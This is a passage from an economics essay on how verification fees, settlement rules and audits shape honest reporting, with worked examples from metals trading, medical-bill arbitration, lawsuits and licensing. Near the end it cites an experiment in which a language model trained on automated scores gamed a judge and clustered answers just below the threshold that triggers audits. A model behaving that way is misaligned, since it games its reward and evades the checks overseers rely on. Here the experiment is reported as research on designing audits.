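The bill's effect changes under other settlement rules. If the verifier's figure is always final, the reports don't affect the settlement, so each party only wants to avoid the bill, and even a $1 bill is enough to make both report the median. If the parties settle on the average of all three figures, no fixed bill is enough, because each unit of exaggeration adds $333 to what the seller receives, however much the seller has already exaggerated. With a $2,000 bill, for example, each party would expect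 to pay $1,000 if both reported 105. Even the most extreme exaggeration could only raise the seller's share to $2,000, so exaggerating by more than 3 units would gain the seller more than it added to the seller's expected share of the bill.

### Final offers

Economists have studied final-offer arbitration much more than the middle-figure rule. According to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015), Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to discourage the extreme positions that parties take in ordinary arbitration when they expect the arbitrator to compromise. Major League Baseball adopted the procedure for salary disputes in 1975, and some US states use versions of it for police and firefighters, who are not allowed to strike.

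*An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) showed that a gap usually remains between the two sides' offers. Early supporters had hoped that the fear of losing to the other side's offer would close it. In both papers' models, the arbitrator has a fair settlement in mind and chooses the nearer offer, and the parties know only the probability of each possible fair settlement.

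The size of the gap follows from the same comparison of gain and cost. Suppose again that the offers are μ + t and μ − t, and leave out the bill for now. Each side wins half the time, so raising its offer by one unit gains the seller w/2 on average. But it also moves the halfway point up by half a unit, which lowers the seller's chance of winning by 1/(2σ√(2π)). Each time the seller loses because of this, it loses the whole gap between the offers, which is worth 2tw. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

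2t = σ√(2π), or about 2.51σ.

*A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) gives a more general version for risk-neutral parties, in which each offer lies 1/(2f) from the median, where f is the height at the median of the probability curve for the arbitrator's view. The less certain the parties are about that view, the flatter the curve and the wider the gap between their offers. If they knew the view exactly, both would offer it.

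In the shipment example the gap is about 7.5 units, with offers of 108.8 and 101.2. Now let the losing side also pay the bill. Losing costs the seller 2tw + C instead of 2tw, and the same calculation gives

2t = σ√(2π) − C/w.

Charging the loser narrows the gap by C/w, the bill converted into units of the disputed quantity. A $2,000 bill narrows the gap by 2 units, to about 5.5. This is a small extension of the standard result, and Brams and Merrill (1988) had already studied what looks like a similar scheme in *Final-Offer Arbitration with a Bonus*, with internal and external bonuses instead of a bill.

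The parties also have a reason to settle early, since each expects to pay half the bill, or $1,000. If they are allowed to make a deal, both would prefer any agreed figure between 104 and 106 to the procedure. This could be a nuisance in a scheme meant to produce independent measurements, because the parties could avoid the bill by agreeing on a figure that suits them both.

### Comparing the settlement rules

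The metals contracts that average the umpire's figure with the nearer report fall between these two rules. The same reasoning gives

1/2 + [1 − Φ(t/σ)] = (t + C/w) / (σ√(2π)).

The table shows how far each party exaggerates under the three rules, in multiples of σ. The left column is the bill divided by wσ, the value of a typical error by the verifier. This ratio is about 0.67 in the shipment example.

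| C/(wσ) | Middle of three | Average with the nearer party | Final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.51 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bill is small, the settlement rule strongly affects how much parties exaggerate. With no bill, parties under the middle-figure rule have no reason to stop exaggerating, because the verifier's figure protects them from their own extreme reports. Under the other two rules, a party that exaggerates more than the other risks losing a large part of the settlement. This supports the suspicion that the cost clause accounts for only a small part of whatever honesty there is in an averaging contract. A bill worth a tenth of wσ reduces exaggeration only from 1.44σ to 1.37σ, and the settlement rule accounts for the remaining restraint.

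As the bill grows, the three rules give nearly the same result, and under all three the parties stop exaggerating when C reaches wσ√(2π), about 2.51wσ. When both reports are very close to μ, the verifier's figure almost always falls outside the range between them, so all three rules choose the nearer report. A small exaggeration then raises the settled figure half the time.

This threshold is proportional to σ, so a more precise verifier lowers it. If the expert examining the shipment had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, a bill of about $2,500 would make both parties report μ. Better measurement can therefore replace a larger penalty. The better expert may well charge more, but a larger bill also encourages both parties to report μ.

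Less exaggeration can come with a less accurate settlement. With C/(wσ) at 0.1, parties in final-offer arbitration exaggerate by 1.20σ, and the settled figure is always that far from μ because it is always one party's report. Under the middle-figure rule they exaggerate by 2.05σ, but the settled figure's standard deviation around μ is only about 0.96σ. A designer might prefer final offers to get useful reports, or the middle figure if the main aim is a fair payment.

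A procedure can also produce honest reports without billing any party. Brams and Merrill (1986), in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, proposed one that is almost the reverse of the middle-figure rule. If the arbitrator's figure lies between the two offers, the nearer offer wins, and if it lies outside them, the arbitrator's figure is final. Both offers then converge to the median if the probability curve is symmetric with a single peak.

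This is because a party no longer gains from an extreme offer when the arbitrator's figure is even more extreme. Raising the seller's offer helps only when the arbitrator's figure lies between the halfway point and that offer, and the seller's greater risk of losing to the buyer's offer outweighs that benefit. Armstrong describes the procedure as settling on the shared figure once the offers have met, whatever the arbitrator's figure is.

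### Risk, optimism and thresholds

These results assume that the parties are risk-neutral. If only the bill is at stake, risk aversion changes nothing, because each party still does best by reporting the median. If more is at stake, it can matter a lot. In one of Armstrong's examples, management and labour disagree about a salary, and the arbitrator's view has a standard deviation of $100. Risk-neutral parties would make final offers about $251 apart, while the offers of two equally risk-averse parties would be only $126 apart.

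When one side is more cautious than the other, the cautious side concedes more and the other exploits this. In Armstrong's example, where labour is cautious and management is bolder, labour asks for less than it would against an equally cautious opponent, and management makes a more extreme offer. Risk aversion should also reduce exaggeration under the middle-figure rule. Exaggerating benefits a seller when the verifier's figure is very high and the seller is already doing well, but it adds to the risk of paying for verification when the seller is doing less well.

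A verification bill of a few thousand dollars is too small for risk aversion to matter much to an AI developer with large revenues, but what the developer stands to gain or lose from the settled figure might be large enough.

The parties also need to agree about what the verifier is likely to find. If they share a mistaken belief, their reports will centre on the mistake. If each believes that the verifier will favour it, their reports will move further apart. Dickinson (2006), in *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism*, found this divergence in final offers, with a larger gap when the optimism was naïve than when the parties' beliefs were more sophisticated. The bill then has less effect on their reports, because each side expects the other to pay it.

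Real disputes can also differ considerably from the equilibrium. Chartock and Whaley (2025) start from the same final-offer model in *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices*. Each side should win half the time in that model, but they find that medical providers won 84% of their payment disputes with US insurers.

The formulas also assume that every unit is worth the same amount, which isn't true when a bonus depends on a threshold. Suppose the price of the shipment is fixed, but the seller receives a $50,000 bonus if the settled figure is 110 or more. The contract uses the middle-figure rule, the buyer reports 105, and both expect the expert to find about 105. If the seller reports 110, it gets the bonus whenever the expert finds at least 110, a probability of about 4.8%. That chance is worth about $2,400, while the seller's expected bill rises by only about $600, so the misreport is worthwhile.

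Reporting 115 would be no better, because the expert would still have to find at least 110, and the seller would be more likely to pay. A party with a threshold to reach therefore has a reason to report a figure exactly at the threshold or just across it. If the bonus were less than about $12,500, or the expected finding were much further from 110, the seller would do better to report 105. Under a compute threshold such as the one in Illinois, developers near the line likewise have much more to gain from a small misreport than developers far from it.

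### If the verifier sees the reports first

All of this assumes that the verifier's figure doesn't depend on the reports. A verifier that reads the reports first may learn from them, and the parties may then try to influence what it learns. *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons, 1988) analyses arbitrators who use the parties' offers to learn about facts that the parties know and the arbitrators don't.

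*Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) models a dispute in which both parties know the true value and the arbitrator has no measurement of it. Exaggerating costs money, for example because a party has to find experts or documents to support its claim, and the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration. The arbitrator knows how easily each party can exaggerate, so it subtracts the expected amount from each claim and works out the true value. The parties exaggerate anyway, because the arbitrator would mark down an honest claim too.

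An arbitrator who knows the true value and can choose any figure between the two claims settles on the true value. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the claims, and both are exaggerated, so the settlement is less accurate. However, the parties spend no more on exaggeration than under ordinary arbitration, and they spend less if one of them can exaggerate more cheaply than the other. Fluet and Gabuthy therefore favour ordinary arbitration when accuracy is very valuable or when the parties are about equally good at exaggerating.

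A verifier with its own instruments needs the reports less, but they could still influence it, perhaps when it decides whether to repeat a surprising measurement. If each extra unit in the seller's report raises the verifier's figure by 0.1 units, the halfway point rises by only 0.4 units relative to that figure, instead of 0.5. Near the equilibrium, this reduces the deterrent effect of the bill by about a fifth. Under the middle-figure rule, the seller also gains from raising the verifier's figure, because that figure is often the one that counts. The parties can avoid both problems by keeping their reports sealed until the verifier has recorded its figure.

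## Evidence from disputes in which the loser pays

In theory, making the loser of final-offer arbitration pay the arbitrator's fee narrows the gap between the two offers by about the size of the fee. The United States has used this arrangement for disputes over medical bills since 2022, and has settled far more cases with it than any metals trade or baseball league has.

### Arbitration over medical bills

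The No Surprises Act protects patients from surprise bills when they receive care outside their insurer's network without choosing to, for example from an anaesthetist at a hospital that is in the network. The insurer instead pays the doctor or hospital (the provider) an initial sum. If the provider thinks the sum is too low, the two sides have 30 business days to negotiate, after which either can ask for an arbitrator. The arbitrator must choose either the insurer's offer or the provider's, according to *Independent Dispute Resolution Process 2024 Data* from CHIR, a health insurance research centre at Georgetown University.

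Both sides pay the arbitrator's fee in advance. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Certified IDR Entity Responsibilities* notes that the arbitrator then refunds the winner's payment, so the loser bears the fee. The rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Administrative Fee* (2023) lets arbitrators charge between $200 and $840 for a single dispute. Each side also pays the government an administrative fee, which neither side gets back. In June 2026 the government cut this fee from $115 to $15, according to the National Law Review's *Final IDR Rules Could Give Employers Some Relief, Eventually* (2026).

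The latest official figures are in *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes started | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Payment decisions | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Decisions that providers won | 88% | 85% |
| Decisions by default | 22% | 17% |
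| Provider win rate without defaults | 87% | 84% |

Officials had expected about 17,000 disputes a year, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. Parties started 200,184 in 2022, when the system opened in April, and 2,559,375 in 2025, according to CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026). The 2025 total is about 150 times the forecast.

The awards have also grown relative to the official benchmark, which is the median rate the insurer paid its in-network providers for the same service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Rosso and Shen (2025), in *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024*, found that the median winning offer in surgery disputes rose from about 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times in late 2024. In neurology disputes, it rose from over 3 times to nearly 17 times. In late 2025, the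 winning offer exceeded the benchmark in about 87% of decisions.

### Whether the fee restrained claims

The fee was not enough to keep claims down. We don't know whether claims would have been even higher without it, because every federal dispute has had the same loser-pays rule and there is nothing to compare them with.

The arithmetic suggests that the effect was small. Suppose the arbitrator charges $500. A provider that expects to win 85% of the time expects to pay only $75 of that, and the insurer expects to pay the other $425. With the old administrative fee of $115, arbitration was worthwhile for the provider if winning would bring in more than

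(0.15 × $500 + $115) / 0.85, or about $224.

With the new $15 fee, the figure is about $106. A loser-pays fee mainly discourages people who expect to lose, and most providers have had little reason to expect to lose.

The sums at stake are usually much larger. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) reports an Employee Benefit Research Institute estimate that arbitration added $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed, or about $3,800 per decision when spread over all 2.2 million decisions in 2025. Georgetown CHIR's *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* gives a higher total of $16.6 billion for the year, but it counts all the costs that would disappear if providers accepted insurers' initial payments.

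The fee also has little effect on the offers. If both sides think the arbitrator's idea of a fair price has a standard deviation of $2,000, the standard model puts their offers about $5,000 apart with no fee and $4,500 apart with a $500 fee. For a claim of a few hundred dollars, the same fee should bring the offers together, but CMS reports that winning offers were higher relative to the benchmark for cheap services than for expensive ones, partly because a small difference in dollars is a large percentage of a small bill. Providers can also batch similar claims into one dispute and spread the fee over them, and about 31% of decisions came from batches.

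The win rate is harder to explain. If both sides understood how arbitrators decide, each should win about half the time, and an insurer that keeps losing should raise its offers. CMS says that insurers often based their offers on the benchmark, while providers often based theirs on earlier payments, including payments from the same insurer. Insurers may therefore have worried that a provider would use a generous offer in one dispute as evidence in the next. If so, it could make sense for an insurer to offer less, lose the dispute, and pay the few hundred dollars.

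### Defaults, ineligible claims and repeat filing

Insurers' missed deadlines explain little of why providers win so often. If one side fails to submit an offer or pay its fees, the arbitrator must choose the other side's offer. Providers won 90% of these defaults in late 2025 and 84% of the other decisions, so excluding the defaults lowers their win rate by only about one percentage point.

Ineligible disputes inflate the volume but not the win rate, because they end without a payment decision. Arbitrators found 19% of disputes ineligible in late 2025, often because a state law applied instead. The share was about 69% in the system's first months, so eligible disputes grew faster than the total, and ineligible filings can't explain the growth.

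Repeat filing matters more, though how much depends on how it is measured. After a decision, the party that started the dispute must wait 90 days before bringing another against the same opponent over a similar service. Congress hoped the parties would use the first decision as a guide and settle the later claims. CMS found that parties start about 11% of disputes after such a waiting period has ended, and said it was unclear whether the waiting period had reduced disputes.

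However, a few large organisations file most of the claims. The ten biggest filers started about 66% of disputes in late 2025. The top three (HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health) started about 38%, or more than 500,000 in six months. A small practice might worry about losing $500 on one case, but for an organisation with 100,000 cases, the fees for lost cases are a predictable business expense. Each decision also helps the organisation predict what arbitrators will accept.

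Georgetown researchers Jack Hoadley and Kennah Watts, quoted in Healthcare Dive, conclude that providers have a clear incentive to keep filing and to ask for more each time. Niskanen Center's *New Data, Same Problem* argues that because awards have no firm anchor, a provider can win with a high offer and then try a higher one. Awards have risen while the loser-pays rule has stayed the same, which is consistent with this account.

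Providers dispute the benchmark. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court found the benchmark unlawful, and argues that insurers' conduct drives the number of claims. If the benchmark is too low, an offer of twice the benchmark may not be an exaggeration. The objection is weaker for offers of 13 or 17 times the benchmark, but a fair price can't be determined from the data.

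Medical billing is a limited guide to verification because an arbitrator can't measure a fair price the way a metals umpire measures gold. Making the loser pay the fee gives both sides a reason to move towards whatever price the arbitrator is likely to accept. If arbitrators accept very high prices, the rule will move both sides towards those prices.

The cut in the administrative fee may provide a better test. The National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Finalize Long-Pending No Surprises Act IDR Operations Rule* (2026) notes that the new regulations leave the standard for choosing between offers unchanged. A rise in small disputes after June 2026 would suggest that fees affect who files, although other parts of the regulations will take effect over the following months and make the comparison less clear. It would be weaker evidence about the effect of making the loser pay, since both sides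 pay the administrative fee whether they win or lose.

### Accountants who settle the price of a business

The sale of a private company can produce a dispute much closer to the one between a mine and a refiner. The buyer and seller may agree on a price weeks or months before the sale closes, and the company's value can change in the meantime. Many contracts therefore adjust the price for the company's working capital on the closing day (roughly, its short-term assets minus its short-term debts).

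The New York City Bar Association's *Purchase Price Adjustment Clauses And Expert Determinations* (2013) includes a sample procedure in which the buyer has 60 days after closing to calculate the working capital and the seller has 30 days to object. If they can't agree within another 30 days, an independent accounting firm decides the disputed items. A firm acting as an expert can gather its own evidence, whereas an arbitrator must rely on what the parties submit. Unlike metals traders who exchange sealed results, the seller sees the buyer's figure before giving its own.

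The Association's sample clauses don't mention who pays the accountant. Contracts that do cover this can charge the party with the greater error, a party whose error exceeds a percentage limit, or both parties in proportion to the amount each loses.

Suppose the buyer calculates working capital of $10 million, the seller claims $14 million, and the accountant finds $13 million and charges $100,000. The buyer was off by $3 million and the seller by $1 million. Under the furthest-pays rule, the buyer pays the whole fee. Under the proportional rule, the buyer pays $75,000 and the seller $25,000, because the buyer lost $3 million of the $4 million in dispute.

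With a percentage limit, the result depends on where the contract sets it. The buyer's figure is about 23% below the accountant's and the seller's is about 8% above. If the limit is 10%, only the buyer is outside it and pays everything. If the limit is 5%, both are outside, and the contract needs another rule to divide the bill. (Audit clauses often use a similar limit when only one party reports.)

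The proportional rule seems fairer to honest parties, because a party that is slightly less accurate than the other pays only slightly more than half. But as in the shipment example, each further step of exaggeration costs less than the one before. The next table shows how much the seller would pay after making different claims if the buyer still reported $10 million and the accountant still found $13 million.

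| Seller's claim | Seller pays, proportional rule | Seller pays, furthest-pays rule |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million | $25,000 | $0 |
| $15 million | $40,000 | $0 |
| $16 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $17 million | $57,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 million | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| $21 million | $73,000 | $100,000 |

Raising its claim from $14 million to $15 million costs the seller another $15,000 under the proportional rule, while raising it from $20 million to $21 million costs less than $3,000. If the seller expects the $21 million claim to raise the accountant's finding by $3,000 or more on average, it should make that claim.

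In symbols, let a be the seller's error, b the buyer's error and C the accountant's fee. The seller pays C × a/(a + b), and each extra dollar of error adds

C × b/(a + b)².

The denominator of this fraction is the square of the gap between the two claims, so the cost of further exaggeration falls quickly as the gap widens, largely regardless of which side widened it. One party's exaggeration therefore makes the other's cheaper. If the buyer had reported $4 million instead of $10 million, raising the seller's claim from $14 million to $15 million would cost only about $8,000.

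The charge under the furthest-pays rule also stops growing, but it jumps at around $16 million, and a seller who can't predict the accountant's finding has to allow for that jump.

Contracts often forbid the accountant to go outside the range between the two claims. The settled figure is then the middle of the three figures, as in some metals contracts, and the earlier shipment example allows a comparison of the two payment rules. With the same $2,000 bill, each party would exaggerate by about 3.8 units under the proportional rule and 3.3 under furthest-pays. Furthest-pays deters exaggeration more because its deterrent depends on how likely the verifier's figure is to fall near the halfway point between the reports, which is its most likely value, whereas the proportional rule's deterrent depends on the lower average likelihood across the whole range between the reports. The difference is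 modest because the bill is small compared with the stake under both rules.

### Charging by the margin of victory

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in lawsuits. In the United States, each side usually pays its own legal costs, while in Britain the loser usually pays both sides' costs. Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, asked whether either rule leads people to sue only when they believe they deserve to win.

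In their model, the plaintiff knows how strong its case is, but the court sees this with some random error. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. Under the American rule, suing is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 10% chance of winning. Under the British rule, a losing plaintiff pays $20,000 and a winning plaintiff keeps the full $100,000, so the threshold rises to about 17%. Both thresholds are low enough that suing can still be worthwhile for plaintiffs who know their cases are weak and hope the court makes a mistake.

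Bebchuk and Chang suggest that courts consider how clearly a party won when deciding whether to shift costs. A plaintiff that loses badly is more likely to have known that its case was weak than one that loses narrowly. The court can set the margin of victory at which costs shift so that a plaintiff with a borderline case expects to break even by suing. Only plaintiffs with stronger cases will then sue.

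Suppose the court is equally likely to overrate and underrate a case, so a borderline plaintiff wins half the time. The right rule depends on the award. With trial costs of $10,000 for each side, it looks like this:

| Award at stake | Rule that gives a borderline plaintiff no expected gain | Chance that costs shift in a borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Defendant pays the plaintiff's costs after losing clearly | 25% |
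| $24,000 | Plaintiff pays the defendant's costs after losing clearly | 20% |
| $30,000 | Plaintiff pays the defendant's costs after any loss | 50% |
| $36,000 | Plaintiff pays the defendant's costs after a loss or a narrow win | 80% |
| $100,000 | None | – |

With the $36,000 award, for example, the borderline plaintiff expects to receive $18,000. It pays its own costs of $10,000 and has an 80% chance of paying the defendant's $10,000, so its expected costs are also $18,000.

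No rule about who pays the costs deters the borderline plaintiff when the award is $100,000, because that plaintiff expects to receive $50,000 and both sides' costs total only $20,000. Even a plaintiff certain to pay all the costs would expect to gain $30,000. Changing who pays can't deter much if the whole bill is small compared with what a party might gain. The umpire's bill in the gold trade has the same weakness.

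Bebchuk and Chang prove that, when the costs are large enough, a family of rules will give plaintiffs the right incentives. But the court must know the stake, both sides' costs and how often it makes errors of each size, and the plaintiff must be risk-neutral. The award in the model is fixed, so the plaintiff decides only whether to sue. The result therefore doesn't show that charging by the margin would stop plaintiffs who do sue from inflating their claims.

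A weakness of the furthest-pays rule is that it uses only the ranking of the two errors. If the buyer is off by 4.9 units and the seller by 5.1, the seller pays the whole bill, even though such a small difference is almost no evidence of who was honest. A version closer to Bebchuk and Chang's idea would split the bill unless one party's error was clearly larger.

### Charging by how close an offer was

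In *Pretrial Bargaining and the Design of Fee-Shifting Rules*, Spier (1994) derives a rule that is closer to the furthest-pays rule. She looked for the allocation of legal costs that would lead the most cases to settle before trial. In her model, the two sides make announcements before trial, and the best rule allocates costs according to how close the court's award is to those announcements.

This resembles Rule 68 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a defendant make a formal offer before trial. A plaintiff who refuses the offer and does no better in court must pay the costs incurred after it was made. In *Marek v. Chesny* (reproduced by FindLaw), the plaintiff turned down $100,000 and won $60,000 at trial. The trial court refused to make the defendants pay the plaintiff's lawyers for work done after the offer, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1985.

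Spier also found that Rule 68 leads to more settlements when one side knows more about the size of the damages, but to fewer when one side knows more about who will win. This is probably because the size of an offer matters less in the second case. Suppose the court will award either $100,000 or nothing. Whether the defendant offers $20,000 or $70,000, the plaintiff will get more than the offer by winning and less by losing, so the rule works like ordinary loser-pays. Charging parties by how close they came to the result therefore requires a result that can fall anywhere on a scale.

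Spier's rule maximises settlements, which is different from making the parties' announcements accurate in practice. Her model uses a direct-revelation mechanism, an idealised procedure in which the parties state their private information and the designer chooses the payments so that honesty is in their interest. A real contract that charges the least accurate party a fixed bill doesn't necessarily set payments that do this.

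Later theory also casts doubt on how general the result is. *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* studies disputes in which both sides have private information and finds that the best rules are "flat" and have no effect on how many cases settle. *Conditional Cost Shifting and the Incidence of Trial* is more favourable to Rule 68. In its model, the defendant has information the plaintiff lacks, and the rule may encourage settlement because the defendant's offer reveals some of it.

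### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can change the rule while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with the medical billing data. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and colleagues (1992) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money, with arbitration if they failed to agree. Some pairs faced ordinary arbitration and others final-offer arbitration, but the arbitrator's idea of a fair award came from the same distribution in both.

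Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration, although supporters of final-offer arbitration had hoped it would reduce them. Disputes were much rarer when failing to agree meant losing the whole sum, so the cost of a dispute did affect behaviour. Optimism of the kind Dickinson studied may be one reason pairs fail to agree.

Coursey and Stanley (1988) tested rules for allocating legal costs in *Pretrial Bargaining Behavior Within the Shadow of the Law*. Their subjects bargained before a simulated trial under the American rule, the British rule or a version of Rule 68. More pairs settled under the British rule and Rule 68 than under the American rule.

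These two experiments are better evidence about settlement than about honesty, because the participants had no private measurement to misreport.

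## When verification happens only sometimes

The earlier calculations of what each party would report assumed that the expert measures every shipment. Measuring every one would usually cost too much, so a party that exaggerates has some chance of keeping its gain and paying nothing.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the parties call the expert at random, and the expert's figure is final whenever they do. A misreport then helps only if nobody checks it. Let G be the gain in that case, p the probability of a check, and Δ the amount by which the misreport raises the reporter's chance of paying the bill after a check. The misreport is profitable when

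(1 − p)G > pΔC.

The left side is the gain times the chance of keeping it. The right side is how much the misreport adds to the reporter's expected bill, since an honest reporter sometimes pays too. To make the misreport unprofitable, p must be at least G/(G + ΔC).

In the shipment example, the buyer reports 105 and both parties expect the expert to find about 105, with a standard deviation of 3. If they don't call the expert, they settle on the average of the two reports. By reporting 111 instead of 105, the seller raises that average by 3 units, so G is $3,000. If they do call the expert, the seller pays for the check whenever the expert finds less than 108, which happens 84% of the time instead of 50%. That adds about $680 to the seller's expected bill. With a check on one shipment in ten, the seller gains an average of $2,700 per shipment from misreporting, and the added verification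 bill averages $68. The parties would have to check 81% of shipments to make misreporting unprofitable.

A fine that grows with the misreport needs far fewer checks. The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing the bill with a fine of $4,500 per unit.

| Seller exaggerates by | Gain if unchecked | Extra expected bill if checked | Checks needed with the $2,000 bill | Checks needed with the fine |
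|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $500 | $132 | 79% | 10% |
| 6 units | $3,000 | $683 | 81% | 10% |
| 12 units | $6,000 | $954 | 86% | 10% |
| 30 units | $15,000 | $1,000 | 94% | 10% |

Exaggerating can add at most $1,000 to the seller's expected bill, but the seller's gain from exaggerating has no such limit, so the bill is least effective at deterring the largest misreports.

The fine would work less well in practice than in the table, where it applies to the true misreport. A real fine would have to use the expert's figure. With a standard deviation of 3, that figure would differ from an honest report of 105 by about 2.4 units on average, so an honest seller would owe an average of about $10,800 per check. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking AI training by auditing a sample of its steps, has a similar problem. If an honest training run has 1,000 intervals, and harmless numerical differences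 would make the auditors reject 10 of them, an audit that samples 20 intervals would reject the honest developer about 18% of the time. The proposal requires the chance of catching a cheat to exceed this false rejection rate. It also requires the cheat to forfeit a deposit large enough to cover the training costs it avoided, the auditors' pay and any other benefit of cheating.

In principle, a large enough fine makes up for very rare checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that a firm that loses nothing from false accusations would choose almost no audits and enormous penalties. In practice, though, the same expected penalty may not deter equally well. In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a language model was trained on automated scores, with occasional audits that used a more trusted score. With the expected penalty held constant, each tenfold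 increase in the audit probability raised the model's win rate with a judge by about 4 percentage points. That favours frequent checks with small penalties, though a language model in training may not respond to penalties as a company would.

### Shading within a tolerance band

Most metals contracts send a lot to the umpire when the two reports differ by more than the splitting limit, L, rather than choosing lots at random. If one party reports honestly, the other can move its report by up to L, and the average by up to L/2, without triggering verification. On the 2,500-ounce gold lot, with a limit of 0.10 percentage points, L/2 is worth $5,625, nearly three times a $2,000 umpire's bill.

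Suppose both parties exaggerate in this way. The shipment holds exactly 105 units, and both parties know it. The band is 12 units wide, and if the reports differ by more than that, an expert who measures without error decides the figure. In the only equilibrium, the seller reports 111 and the buyer 99, so they settle on 105 and nobody pays the expert. If either exaggerated slightly more, the expert would find 105 and that party would pay the expert. If the buyer reported 105 instead, the average would rise to 108 and the buyer would lose $3,000. An observer who relied on the reports would think the parties disagreed by 12 units, although both know the true figure.

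Measurement error makes shading riskier. Suppose each party's measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 units, and the buyer reports honestly. A seller who added the full 12 units would send half the shipments to the expert. The seller does best by adding about 8.7 units, which sends about 12% of shipments to the expert. The seller still gains about $3,600 per shipment after paying its verification bills.

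When both parties shade, measurement error also makes the band much more expensive. By the same calculation, each party exaggerates by about 5.9 units in equilibrium, so about 46% of shipments go to the expert, compared with almost none if both reported honestly. On average the parties still settle on the true figure, so neither gains, and each pays about $460 per shipment for the expert. A high rate of umpire cases can therefore indicate shading by both sides, as well as poor laboratories or a narrow limit.

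### Audit clauses

Royalty agreements and software licences often use the single-reporter rule with a tolerance band. The licensee reports its sales or number of users and pays accordingly, and the licensor may send an auditor to inspect the records. The licensor normally pays the auditor, but the licensee pays if it has underpaid by more than a set percentage, often 5% or 10%.

Suppose a licensee owes $1 million, the threshold is 5%, an audit costs $30,000, and the licensor audits one year in five. The licensee must make up any shortfall the auditor finds. If it underpays by just under $50,000, it expects to gain about $40,000 and won't have to pay for an audit. If it underpays by $55,000, it expects to keep $44,000 but pay $6,000 towards audits, which leaves $38,000. So it has a reason to keep its underpayment just under the threshold.

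However, because the auditor's bill is fixed, it deters only a narrow range of shortfalls. A licensee does better with a shortfall above $57,500 than with one just under the threshold. If licensees avoid shortfalls that large, it is probably because large shortfalls are harder to hide, or because licensees fear losing the licence or facing a fraud claim.

The clause gives even less protection on small contracts. If the licensee owes $100,000, a licensor that suspects a 4% shortfall would have to spend $30,000 to recover $4,000. The licensee can underpay by that much every year with little fear of an audit.

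The language model experiment also tested a version in which auditors checked answers when two easily computed scores disagreed by more than a threshold. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a 3.7% excess of answers just below that threshold (uncertainty range 0.1% to 7.5%). Random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, produced an excess of 0.1%. The avoidance was limited, since the share of answers that crossed the threshold rose during training from the planned 5% to 8.2%. A licensor could weaken the incentive to stay under a threshold by making the licensee's share of the audit cost rise gradually with the shortfall.

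### Which reports to check

Economists have studied how to get honest reports with as few checks as possible. Robert Townsend started this work in 1979 with a model of lending in which the borrower knows what its project earned and the lender must pay to find out. If the lender can't check at random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender checks only if the borrower says it can't repay. A borrower who can repay has no reason to lie about its earnings, because it owes the same sum whatever it earned and the lender would check if it claimed it couldn't repay.

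*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) allows random checks. It models a collector of taxes or tribute who doesn't know a person's wealth but can pay for an audit that reveals it exactly. The collector can't take more than the person has.

In the paper's numerical example, half the people have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. An audit costs 1. The scheme below raises the most money after audit costs.

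| Reported wealth | Payment if there is no audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

Anyone the collector catches lying loses everything. A person who has 3 and reports it truthfully keeps 0.8. If that person reports 2, there is an 80% chance of no audit, which would leave them with 1, so they keep 0.8 on average. If they report 1, there is a 40% chance of no audit, which would leave them with 2, so they again keep 0.8 on average. Lying therefore gains nothing, and the collector audits no more than necessary.

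The scheme audits low reports most, because a dishonest person would want to report low, and never audits the highest report. It also rewards honesty, since a person who truthfully reports 2 gets the whole payment back if audited. Border and Sobel show that in every efficient scheme of this kind, an honest person is at least as well off after an audit as without one. The furthest-pays rule can leave an honest party worse off after an audit, since that party may owe the whole bill.

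Border and Sobel cap the penalty at the person's wealth. Without a cap, an authority could deter people at almost no cost by combining a tiny chance of being caught with a huge penalty, as in earlier work on crime by Gary Becker and George Stigler. Border and Sobel also have to rule out promising enormous rewards for honesty with a tiny probability of payment, which would work equally well in theory, but nobody would believe the promise.

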